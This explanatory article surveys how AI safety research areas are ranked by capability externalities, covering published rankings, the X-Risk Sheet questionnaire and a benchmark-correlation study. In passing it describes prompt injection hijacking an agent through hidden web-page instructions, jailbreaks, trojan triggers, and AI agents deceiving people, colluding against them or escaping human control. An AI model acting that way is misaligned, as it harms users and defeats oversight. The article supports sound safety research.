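# Ranking AI safety research areas by their capability externalities

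## What a capability externality is and why research areas are ranked by it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse, or a system's pursuit of aims its developers never intended. Some of this work also makes AI more capable in general, or brings capable AI sooner, and this side effect is called a capability externality. Economists use the word externality for an effect on people outside a transaction, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applied it to safety work that also raises a model's general abilities. Researchers and funders who fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe tend to prefer work with small capability externalities, so they need a way to rank research areas by them.

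General capabilities are abilities that help with a very wide range of tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning about typical problems and making sequences of decisions. A fuller list would add prediction, planning, research, optimization, carrying out clear instructions, and being helpful and informative. It would also include efficiency, so a method that halves the cost of training a model counts even if the model is no smarter. Skill in a single application, such as climate modeling, is not a general capability. Many safety researchers set out to improve helpfulness and instruction-following, and much of the argument starts from this overlap between safety goals and general capabilities.

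### Direct and indirect externalities

An externality is direct when the safety method or finding itself makes models more capable or cheaper to train. For instance, a team can try to stop a model from making false statements by training it to know more, which also makes it better at nearly everything else.

An externality is indirect when safety work brings capability sooner through sales, investment, attention or staff, without directly improving any model. For example, an attacker can hijack an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, by hiding instructions in a web page it reads (prompt injection). A defense against this doesn't make the agent more intelligent, but a company may be more willing to buy the agent because of it, and the revenue helps pay for the next model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio,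 Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes reliability and security concerns as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents, and calls progress on them "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard".

The effect can also occur through automated research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow AI of human-level generality, notes that developers cannot make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems for such research. If safety work lets a laboratory trust its agents to run experiments, the next generation of models may arrive earlier.

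Writers on the subject often say "dual-use" instead, but they use the term in more than one sense. Nuclear technology is dual-use because it can be used for electricity or for bombs. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* distinguishes this sense from another, in which research is an important prerequisite for both good and bad technologies later on. A theorem about learning could be dual-use in this second sense even if it had no immediate use.

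### The eight areas

- Preference learning trains a model on human judgments of which outputs are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.
- Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge AI work that people cannot easily check unaided, for example by having one model criticize another's answer.
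- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model.
- Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to inputs that an attacker designs to make it fail. With chatbots the usual attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.
- Dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or biology. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, contrasts it with the ordinary benchmark. A benchmark usually asks whether a model can perform a task, while this kind of evaluation has to find out how that performance changes a credible path to harm.
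- Weight security protects a model's trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, against theft.
- Formal verification produces a computer-checked proof that a program, network or argument meets a stated specification.
- Governance and public advocacy cover laws, standards, international agreements and campaigns. They yield no training method, so any externality they have is almost bound to be indirect.

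### Why the side effect matters

More capability can improve safety as well as harm it. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of the online textbook AI Safety Book, gives the example of language models, which get better at avoiding harmful answers as they become more capable but may also get better at deceiving people. If a project raises capability about as much as it raises safety, the safety gain alone does not show whether total risk went down.

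Capability externalities can also reduce the time available for safety research. Researchers use today's AI systems to do this work, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what happens if development goes twice as fast. Each generation of systems is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use it. The expected amount of safety progress is then lower at every level of capability. The paper is about a race between rival developers, but the same arithmetic applies to acceleration from any source, including safety research.

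Adding researchers cannot always make up for lost time. Suppose a safety problem takes four two-year experiments, each depending on the result of the last, and dangerous systems are nine years away. If a side effect of research brought those systems forward by eighteen months, the problem would not be solved in time, however many researchers worked on it. A single paper is unlikely to move the date that much, but whether a whole research area could is a hard empirical question.

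### The safety-capabilities balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to report general capability alongside the safety results they would normally report. Suppose two researchers each improve on model A's safety score by the same amount. Model B is no better than A at anything else, while model C is also more capable in general. Only B is a clear improvement, because C's safety gain may be no larger than any equally capable model would have shown, and its added capability brings its own benefits and dangers. The relation between safety and general capability is called the safety-capabilities balance. Research improves this balance by making differential safety progress, which means improving safety beyond what rising general capability would have brought anyway.

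Their example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything a model met in training. They plotted image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, against their ability to detect anomalies. Ordinary classifiers fall along a rising line, with more accurate classifiers also detecting anomalies better, though nobody was trying for that. A method that only moves a model up this line adds nothing for safety that ordinary progress would not have added. Other methods move a model above the line, improving detection with little change in accuracy. Progress along the line is also limited, since extending it to perfect accuracy gives a detection score of only about 88 percent.

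A safety goal can also combine several goals. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (stating the right degree of confidence) and honesty (asserting only what the model holds to be true). Accuracy is a general capability, so a researcher who wants truthful models with smaller capability externalities would do better to work on calibration and honesty. The size of an externality can therefore depend as much on the target chosen within an area as on the area.

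Hendrycks and Mazeika respond to two arguments for advancing capabilities. Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study the dangers of capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already work on plenty of important safety problems, and that safety researchers can leave capability gains to others because that work is obviously not neglected relative to its value. Other teams say they should get to powerful AI first because they have the best motives. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it highly dubious that anyone can count on a lasting lead, and they doubt that racing would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety.

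They also speak of improving a safety-capabilities "ratio", and here some care is needed. A trivial project with no side effect at all has an infinite ratio. A simple sum does better:

net benefit = S − x·A

Here S is the reduction in risk from the safety gain, A is the acceleration in months, and x is the risk that each month of acceleration adds. If x is 3, a project with S = 20 and A = 2 reduces risk by a net 14, while a project that causes no acceleration but improves safety only slightly, with S = 1 and A = 0, reduces it by 1. Ranking areas by capability externality is a way of estimating A, but not S or x. People disagree most about x. Someone who thinks acceleration is nearly harmless will set x close to zero and have little use for the ranking.

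### Can anyone sort research by its effects?

Ranking research areas by their capability externalities assumes that people can predict what a piece of research will do. Richard Ngo doubts this in *Defining alignment research* (2024). Ngo considers alignment (roughly, the match between an AI system's goals and what people want of it) and capability useful properties to look for in AI systems, but thinks research is hard to sort into "alignment" and "capabilities" by its effects, because deep understanding seldom serves only one purpose. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that apply to every object on Earth, and Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led to principles for all of life. Ngo expects big breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to be useful in just as many ways.

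The essay's examples come from several of the eight areas. RLHF makes language models more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. Scalable oversight can catch misbehavior, but it will probably also become important for making good training data. Ngo cites a study in which AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". Interpretability lets researchers inspect a model's thinking, and also adjust its internal signals to draw out more capable behavior.

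Ngo adds that researchers disagree about which effects are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers alignment extremely difficult, regards most existing research as useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano has defended work on RLHF. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, give a clearer example: hallucinations, the falsehoods that language models make up. A researcher who worries about incompetent systems spreading misinformation will see a reduction in hallucinations as a gain in safety. A researcher who worries about very competent systems escaping human control may see the same reduction as an added danger, unless specific countermeasures come with it. In terms of the sum above, the two could agree exactly on A and still disagree about x.

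Another complaint is that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research. It improves performance in a narrow domain and is unlikely to generalize far, and Ngo calls it applications research. Counting everyone who does it as a capabilities researcher distorts comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers.

These objections weigh heavily against a sharp border between safety research and capability research, but ranking research areas requires only differences of degree. Ngo's own replacement scheme relies on such differences. Ngo places research on a grid by how much it focuses on rare, worst-case failures and how much it tries to understand a model's thinking rather than its behavior. Scaling up models is in one corner and the mathematical theory of agents is in the opposite one, with a spectrum between them. Ngo grants that the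 placing of each field is subjective. The grid also doesn't measure externalities, since interpretability is toward its alignment end but is also on Ngo's list of work that may advance capabilities. A commenter on Ngo's essay argues more directly for differences of degree. The commenter concedes that much research serves both purposes, but argues that shallow, average-case methods are often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment.

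Research areas do seem to differ in their capability externalities. Bengio and colleagues expect more reliable agents to encourage adoption, but they think that some other work, including certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, gives a company hardly any competitive edge. They compare this work to the safety information that rival aircraft makers share. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* is more pessimistic about the overlap between safety and capabilities but still finds variation. It argues that AI systems are bad at safety research for many of the same reasons that they are bad at AI research generally, such as weak reasoning on questions where nobody can check the answer, so fixing these weaknesses would speed up both. It suggests that making models less aware that they are undergoing a safety test would have limited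 spillover.

Ngo's point about unpredictability is somewhat weaker when ranking areas instead of papers, because an area has a track record, which a single project lacks. But areas can still be unpredictable. *Differential acceleration* gives the example of the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a modest trick for getting better answers and helped lead to the reasoning models that followed. One surprise of that size could outweigh everything else in an area's record.

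### Four questions to ask of every area

1. Does the output itself make models more capable? This is the direct externality and the easiest to test. A researcher can measure a model's general abilities with and without the safety method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

2. Does it remove a barrier to sale or release? A method can leave every capability score where it was and still decide whether a developer ships a product, or whether a cautious customer buys it.

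3. How soon would others have done it? What matters is counterfactual impact, the difference a piece of work makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a company would have found the same method three months later, the lead time is three months, and the work brought the method forward by no more than that. The same discount applies to the safety benefit. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* treats this as a dangerous line of argument and gives Christiano's defense of RLHF as an instance. The warning has some force, because small accelerations add up when many people excuse themselves in the same way, but a short lead time does shrink the effect of any one contribution.

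4. Does it supply developers with attention, staff or measuring tools? A striking demonstration of danger can draw investors, people who train in safety may go on to build models, and a test of a dangerous skill can double as a target for developers to aim at. Much turns on who is listening. Andrew Critch (2024), in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, reports having no trick for telling which areas of AI are safer to advance, and advises researchers to work out who will receive their ideas and what those people will choose to do with them.

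## Earlier rankings and the screening rules of researchers and funders

Two published rankings of research areas differ greatly because they are based on different side effects. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) scores ten areas, focusing mostly on what companies would do with the results. A post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series (Hendrycks and Woodside, 2022) judges twelve areas by how progress in each would affect models' general capabilities.

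### Critch's scores for ten areas

Critch uses "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. An area's helpfulness score reflects whether the products and services likely to come out of it would make such a catastrophe less likely. Anyone can use published research, so an area scores badly if its most likely users would do little for safety or would do harm. Neglect is how far an area's technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks it needs, so a fashionable area can still be neglected. The figures for 2030 are forecasts, and the growth of commercial AI already provides some evidence of how accurate they are.

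| Area | What researchers in it try to do | Helpfulness (of 10) | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Make systems' reasoning and decisions understandable to people | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Design algorithms for making group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
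| Human-robot interaction | Improve the ways people and machines work together | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Make systems' decisions meet some definition of fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimization | Keep systems from causing unintended changes while they pursue a task | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Find definitions and theorems about agents and their decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
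| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several agents to interact | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Make systems cope with conditions unlike those they met in training | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | Learn what people want in a form that can guide an AI agent | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective" and gave essentially no weight to other researchers' judgment. The scores came mostly from two years of work with David Krueger on a longer report, which covered twenty-nine research directions according to CHAI's announcement (2020).

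The high scores are based on Critch's theory about regulation. Critch thinks technical research does the most good when it makes a public demand on AI companies look feasible, because lawmakers seldom require what seems impossible. A large company can easily dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the method for meeting it is ten years of research away. This is harder if the method is one year away, and harder still if it already exists. Fairness and interpretability research already supplies such methods, and Critch expects computational social choice to meet a future demand.

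Critch also expects interpretability to help developers avoid misjudging their own systems, and to let rival institutions or countries see enough of each other's AI to cooperate and sign treaties. To argue for accountability, Critch compares technology companies with pharmaceutical companies. A pharmaceutical company that wants to develop a virus needs certification, follows standard safety protocols and submits to outside audits, whereas in 2020 a technology company could experiment with almost any algorithm in private. Critch hopes that researchers' growing unease about black-box products will extend to black-box companies.

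Critch gives the two lowest scores to preference learning and out-of-distribution robustness because of commercial demand for them. He expects preference learning to mostly help companies model consumers well enough to make products they want to use and advertisements they want to click on. He expects out-of-distribution robustness to mostly help companies deploy more AI sooner. He also argues that alignment research in general has a similar problem, because if developers can make powerful systems do what users want, they will release them faster, and governments will have less time to agree on treaties about their use.

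Daniel Filan, in a comment on Critch's post, disputed the theory behind the high scores. Filan argued that many demands for accountability will be unjust or will do little for existential safety, and that established companies sometimes capture their regulator and get rules that are lenient for them and strict for newcomers. If Filan is right, the value of a method that makes regulation easier depends on the quality of the resulting regulation. This would weaken the case for accountability and fairness research more than the case for interpretability research, which also helps developers directly.

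### What a score of 1 means

Helpfulness is closer to the whole net benefit, S − x·A, than to the acceleration A, so it does not measure capability externality. A low score can come from a small safety gain, a large acceleration or both. When challenged, Critch explained that the low score for robustness meant that contributing to it does little direct good, not that the work "shortens timelines". Another commenter noticed a related problem with agent foundations. The single score of 3 suggests "not much use" and hides Critch's point that the area could be extremely helpful in some hands and harmful in others.

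The score of 1 for robustness also depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Paul Christiano, commenting on the post, suspected that Critch was assuming a company releases a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Robustness research would then bring the release date forward, but the system would be only as reliable at release as it would have been without the research. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 12. If the product's reliability is 5, the company can't release it until its speed reaches 7. If researchers raise its reliability to 7, the company can release it at a speed of 5. The product still comes out sooner, but it is slower and more reliable than it would otherwise have been.

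Critch accepted the fixed-bar description and defended it, saying that reliability matters so much in real deployment decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. Neither of them offered data. The importance of reliability presumably varies by product, since a hospital may insist on a maximum error rate while someone drafting emails will accept mistakes from a fast and cheap assistant. A ranker who gives robustness a low score on these grounds is making a claim about buyers, and could check it by asking them.

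Christiano's second objection seems stronger. Critch points out that people may soon delegate tasks to AI systems a million times over. To be even 55 percent sure that none of a million such acts leads to catastrophe, one needs to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each. Critch then asks how anyone could know that an act is safe to repeat a million times because it was safe the first thousand times, when the setting keeps changing. Critch offers this as a reason to learn about robustness, not a reason to think that progress in it helps. But as Christiano replied, finding out whether a system will keep a property that researchers can test only during training is basically the goal of the field.

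The score for preference learning depends on where one thinks the main danger lies. Christiano gave the usual case for alignment, which is that if designers can better control what their systems are trying to do, those systems are less likely to competently do something nobody wants. Critch worries more about what happens when many people and institutions all have powerful AI that obeys them, and considers this kind of failure more likely than a single system with the wrong aims. On his view, giving everyone a more obedient system could speed up a destructive outcome. Someone who thinks single misaligned systems are the main danger has reason not to adopt the score of 1, even if they agree with Critch about advertising.

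### The externality verdicts of 2022

For each area, Hendrycks and Woodside asked how much general progress in AI would help with the problem and how much progress on the problem would help general capabilities. The table gives their answers to the second question.

| Area | Expected effect on general capabilities | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (models that avoid gaining more power than they need) | Reduces them, because the model has fewer options | None given |
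| Honesty | Much easier to keep small than with truthfulness | Lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge and draw out more advanced abilities |
| Moral decision-making | Readily avoidable | Researchers must not train on task preferences or build better models of the world for the purpose |
| Automated moral philosophy | Can be small | Very large if the system gets better at research in general |
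| Adversarial robustness | Almost none for image models | Adversarial text written by people seems to improve language models |
| Anomaly detection | Especially easy to avoid | None given |
| Calibration | None by default | None given |
| Trojans (hidden misbehavior that a secret trigger sets off) | Unlikely | None given |
| Transparency (their name for interpretability) | None so far | Broader study of models, such as how performance grows with scale, may have some |
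| AI for cyberdefense | Mostly engineering that leaves the underlying models alone | Work should be clearly defensive, such as detectors |
| AI forecasting for political leaders | Mostly engineering that leaves the underlying models alone | People should discourage the work if it starts to feed general capabilities |
| Cooperative AI | Avoidable with care | Some methods would just make agents better at games |

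Hendrycks and Woodside included only problems where they thought researchers could avoid capability externalities, so their list is not a fair sample of safety research, and nearly every verdict was bound to be favorable. For instance, they give no entry to learning people's preferences about tasks and mention it only as something to avoid.

Most of the verdicts rest on a few sentences of reasoning. The verdict on image robustness has the firmest support, because researchers in that field routinely report accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it, greatly lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. The verdict on transparency is based on the field's track record. By 2022, transparency findings had not helped anyone improve a model, but that is weak evidence about what later and better tools would do.

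### Rules of thumb

The verdicts imply some general rules, which are more useful because they apply to single projects and to areas outside the table.

- Leave the model fixed. Most anomaly detection and many calibration methods take a trained model as it is and extract a better warning signal or a better estimate of confidence from it. The model cannot become more accurate if nobody changes it.
- Choose the narrow version of a goal. Honesty is narrower than truthfulness, which also includes knowing more. Moral philosophy is narrower than research.
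- Avoid training on task preferences, such as which of two summaries people like better. As Hendrycks and Woodside put it, "humans prefer smarter models". They would have researchers model lasting values such as wellbeing and impartiality instead.
- Use abilities that models already have. A system that weighs the consequences of its actions has to predict them, but a safety researcher can borrow an existing model for the predictions.
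- Use a safety metric that does not improve merely because the model got more accurate.

Calibration shows why the choice of metric matters. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probability a model assigns to its answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always assigns 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always assigns 90 percent confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.09. A researcher who went by the Brier score would report a large gain that came entirely from accuracy. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend measures such as expected calibration error, which compares confidence with the actual rate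 of success and is zero for both models.

The rule about fixed models has a gap, as their own entry on honesty shows. A lie detector doesn't change the model, but if it shows that the model contains information missing from its answers, a developer can try to extract that information. An unchanged model can therefore become more useful, because what it can do depends partly on how people elicit answers from it. The rules also don't address indirect externalities.

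### Where the two rankings agree and clash

Both rankings place preference learning low, but for different reasons. Critch objects that it helps sell products, while Hendrycks and Woodside object that it makes models more capable. These reasons are independent and could both be true, so together they make the low ranking more credible than either would alone.

Both also rate interpretability fairly favorably, but they seem to disagree about whether it needs more people. Critch gave it 6 out of 10 for neglect in 2020. Hendrycks and Woodside gave it their lowest mark for neglectedness, citing a large community and tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define neglect. Hendrycks and Woodside count the people and money in a field, while Critch counts the technical progress still missing. By Critch's definition, a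 crowded field is still neglected if it has achieved little, and Hendrycks and Woodside do think that interpretability research had achieved little. The choice of definition can also change Critch's score for a single area. Critch gave human-robot interaction a 4 for 2020 because Critch would like nearly all AI researchers to move into it, but says the score would have been a 3 for a reader who just wants to find a small field.

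The rankings differ most on robustness. Critch gives out-of-distribution robustness a score of 1, tied with preference learning for last place. Hendrycks and Woodside give adversarial robustness and anomaly detection their highest rating for importance and see little risk of externalities from either. These subjects overlap with Critch's, although a robust system keeps working in unusual conditions and an anomaly detector only notices them. Critch's reading list for out-of-distribution robustness includes a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel on detecting out-of-distribution examples.

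A method can meet one standard and fail the other. An anomaly detector that leaves general capabilities unchanged has no direct externality, but it has an indirect one if it lets a company release a product it would otherwise have held back. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the worry that safety work leads to earlier release only where that work gives people a false sense of security, but Critch's point applies equally when the sense of security is justified.

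Robustness methods also differ in how much companies want them. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that most image classifiers in real use are not adversarially trained, because adversarial training lowers accuracy, takes more computing time and is harder to implement. A method that companies don't use is unlikely to bring their products to market sooner. Critch's argument is therefore stronger against methods that improve general reliability with little overhead than against defenses with high overhead, and a single score for all robustness methods is too coarse.

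The authors differ less over research on agents that interact with each other. Critch gives multi-agent reinforcement learning a 2, expecting companies to use it to run fleets of fast machines, while Hendrycks and Woodside rate cooperative AI as highly important. But Critch singles out cooperation among separately trained agents as the most promising part of the area, and all three authors warn that agents who learn to cooperate may also learn to collude against people. To counter this, Hendrycks and Woodside propose giving agents broad dispositions, such as a readiness to help strangers, that are of little use to a closed group of colluding agents.

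### The X-Risk Sheet

Rankings of areas cannot determine how a single paper affects safety and capabilities. To assess individual papers, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet, a fifteen-item questionnaire that authors can fill in and attach to their work ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The first eight items are about how the research might make advanced AI safer, the next six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for anything else.

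In the part on balance, authors first explain in writing how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. They then have to argue against themselves and name a way in which it could hasten capabilities or catastrophe. After that come four boxes, which they tick if the answer is yes:

- Does the work advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, planning, helpfulness or following clear instructions?
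- Is the skill in question one that general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predicts in people?
- Does the safety gain come along with, or as a result of, gains in other capabilities?

An earlier item covers the opposite problem. Authors tick it if the method greatly reduces capability or economic value, since developers under competitive pressure will probably not adopt such a method unless regulation forces them to. Hendrycks and Mazeika tick this box for adversarial training. Power-averseness has the same difficulty, and Hendrycks and Woodside question whether any military would want it. Reducing capabilities is therefore no advantage in a safety method, which ideally would not affect them.

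Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers, two of which they had helped to write. One of those two was on a set of text adventure games for testing whether agents behave morally. In its sheet, they acknowledged that the team had contributed to general capabilities research by modifying a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently, so that the experiments would run in reasonable time. They still left the box for general goals blank because, they argued, the change was a minor part of the work and other tools offered similar speed.

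They reasoned in much the same way on two other sheets. On the sheet for adversarial training, they mention that other researchers had used the technique to improve language models, but set this aside as a one-off gain from different work. On the sheet for their anomaly detection method, they say the field could improve active learning, in which a model picks the examples it will learn from, but that there had been little crossover so far. Each excuse is reasonable, but on all three sheets they name a route from the research to general capabilities and leave the box for general goals blank.

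*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) includes a less reassuring sheet. The paper studies RLHF with several human teachers who know different things. Standard methods treat all feedback as equally reliable. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers, each an expert on different situations, and used their feedback to train agents on two simple control tasks. In the first task, making a simulated figure walk, agents earned an average reward of 259 with feedback from a randomly chosen teacher and 890 when the best-informed teacher answered each query. In the second, balancing a pole on a cart, the average rose from 396 to 756.

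Daniels-Koch and Freedman concede that learning from human feedback has already brought remarkable gains in language generation, that improving it further may hasten existential risk, and that it may let people with less expertise train advanced systems for antisocial purposes. Their work might also contribute to making agents more helpful and better at research. They argue that AI improves fastest at goals that are easy to specify, such as getting people to click on links, and that better learning from feedback would help it catch up at goals that are hard to specify, such as alignment research. They expect a net benefit but say they are unsure, and they refer readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposite view.

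Their experiment could not have settled the matter because its only measure is reward, which reflects how well the agent does the task its teachers had in mind. A higher reward means that the agent performs better, and it may also mean that the agent better understands what people want, which is the safety goal. Without a separate safety score, the experiment cannot compare the gain in safety with the gain in capability.

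### Can authors screen their own work?

Published sheets are poor evidence on whether the questionnaire ever stops a project, because researchers who dropped their work after filling one in would have no paper to attach it to. But the design does not encourage stopping. Hendrycks and Mazeika state on the form that no single answer decides whether a paper reduces existential risk, and they set no number of ticks that should count against a paper. Researchers fill in the form when the work is finished and they have a strong incentive to publish. They also assess their own work, and the blank boxes above show how much the wording leaves to their judgment.

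A more basic limit is that a reader's judgment of one paper's sheet depends on their view of its research area. Daniels-Koch and Freedman write that the details of their own project are unlikely to outweigh a reader's view of reward modeling in general. Reward modeling means training a model to predict human judgments and using it to train another model. Someone who thinks that preference learning does more harm than good will not change their mind because one paper on it is modest and careful.

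Self-assessment still has some use, though the sheet works better as a record of possible externalities than as a filter. Hardly anyone outside the team would have known about the faster text generation if the team hadn't had to name a weakness on the sheet. An admission like that gives later researchers something definite to check, such as whether others adopted the modified code.

### Conditions on funding and publication

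Funders can ask about capability externalities before work starts and refuse to fund it. The 2022 post by Hendrycks and Woodside contains several conditions that would fit in a grant agreement. They want externalities to be minimal in any research area that operates at scale, and they say people should discourage any safety work once it appears to be contributing to general capabilities. They also list criticisms of AI for cyberdefense that they do not necessarily share, including that funders should pay only for exploratory work before making large commitments and should strongly discourage anything that improves attacks.

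To enforce conditions like these, someone has to notice when a project violates them. But "minimal" sets no numerical threshold, and a grantee who has found something exciting is unlikely to report that it has become too useful. A funder could partly address this by having applicants name a capability metric alongside the safety metric in the proposal and report both at each renewal. This would reveal a method that makes models smarter, but not one that only makes them easier to sell.

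Researchers can also do the work and keep the results private. Critch considers this option for agent foundations, where a very good theory of human decisions might help advertisers control public opinion. Critch sees no need for great secrecy, because fundamental theoretical results are hard to explain even deliberately and so are unlikely to spread by accident. Critch would rather have researchers apply the theory to areas such as interpretability and fairness than to speeding up machine learning in general. The argument against great secrecy does not apply to a training trick that fits in a few lines of code, which a competitor could copy within days of reading about it.

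## Measuring how closely safety scores follow general capability

The X-Risk Sheet relies on researchers' judgment of their own work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace this kind of judgment with measurement. They tested dozens of language models and checked whether the models that scored higher on safety benchmarks were simply the more capable ones. For about half of the benchmarks, they largely were. "Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety, which is easy to do when more capable models score higher on a safety benchmark.

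### The method

The method starts from a matrix of scores, B, with one row for each model and one column for each capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores wouldn't count more.

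They then combined each model's 12 results into one capability score. A plain average would give every benchmark the same weight. Principal component analysis instead finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible, which in practice favors benchmarks that rise and fall with the rest. The weights form a vector of length 1, called the first principal component (PC1), and

capability score of model i = (B · PC1)ᵢ

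This single score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variance in the chat models' benchmark results. It accounted for 78.3 percent among 27 base models, the raw text predictors that developers turn into chat models. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. A score only shows where a model stands within its group, so a different group would produce different scores.

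The last step compares the models' order on capability with their order on a safety benchmark, after adjusting the safety scores so that higher always means safer. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Ren and colleagues call the result the capabilities correlation and give it as a percentage. It is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

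Suppose five models take two capability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Math | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | −1.5 | 30 | 80 |
| B | 30 | 70 | −0.5 | 45 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 50 | −1.0 | 35 | 40 |
| D | 50 | 80 | 1.0 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 60 | 90 | 2.0 | 50 | 50 |

Because there are only two capability tests and their scores rise together, both weights are 1/√2. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average in math and 0.71 below average in reading, so its capability score is (−1.41 − 0.71)/√2 = −1.5. From least to most capable, the models are A, C, B, D, E.

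On truthfulness the order is A, C, B, E, D. Compared with the capability ranking, only D and E swap places, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2/(5 × 24) = 0.9, or 90%. On jailbreak resistance the order is C, E, B, D, A. Model A moves four ranks, E three and C one, so Σd² is 26 and ρ is −30%. A developer could expect a better score on truthfulness, but not on jailbreak resistance, just from building a more capable model.

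### Results by area

As a reference point for a high correlation, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Among chat models, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark that correlates about this strongly with general capability is hard to tell apart from a capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 40% as low.

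| Area | Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| Preference learning | Chatbot Arena (users' votes between two answers) | 62.1% | not reported |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 77.7% | 80.4% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 88.8% | 90.5% |
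| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice (common misconceptions) | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS (recognizing moral considerations) | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| Machine ethics | Sycophancy (not repeating the user's views back) | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | ANLI (reasoning questions chosen to fool older models) | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial robustness | GCG (jailbreaks that a computer search produces) | −28.4% | −61.5% |
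| Adversarial robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −79.2% |
| Dangerous capabilities | WMDP biosecurity (lack of hazardous knowledge) | −87.5% | −92.5% |

The benchmarks for preference learning and scalable oversight correlate with general capability about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with each other. GPQA is now a standard capability benchmark, although it was also intended for oversight experiments. WMDP correlates negatively with capability because Ren and colleagues reversed its score. More capable models correctly answer more of its questions about making weapons, so their reversed scores are lower.

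The correlation between adversarial robustness and general capability depends on the benchmark. ANLI was hard for the models available when it was released, but more capable models now score higher on it. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and misleading sentences to ordinary language tasks, has a 65.5% correlation with capability, compared with 61.7% for the same tasks without the attacks, so the attacks did little to separate it from capability. Jailbreak tests do seem to measure something other than capability. Image models show the same split. The correlation is 97.9% for natural photographs that are hard to classify and −41.8% for pictures that an attacker has altered.

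Machine ethics similarly divides into knowing what is right and acting on it. Ren and colleagues found that general capability correlates highly with scores for moral knowledge and negatively with scores for sycophancy and for behavior in text adventure games. But they warn against using this distinction to predict other results. Their main criticism of earlier debates is that nearly every area had plausible arguments on both sides, and these arguments did not predict the correlations.

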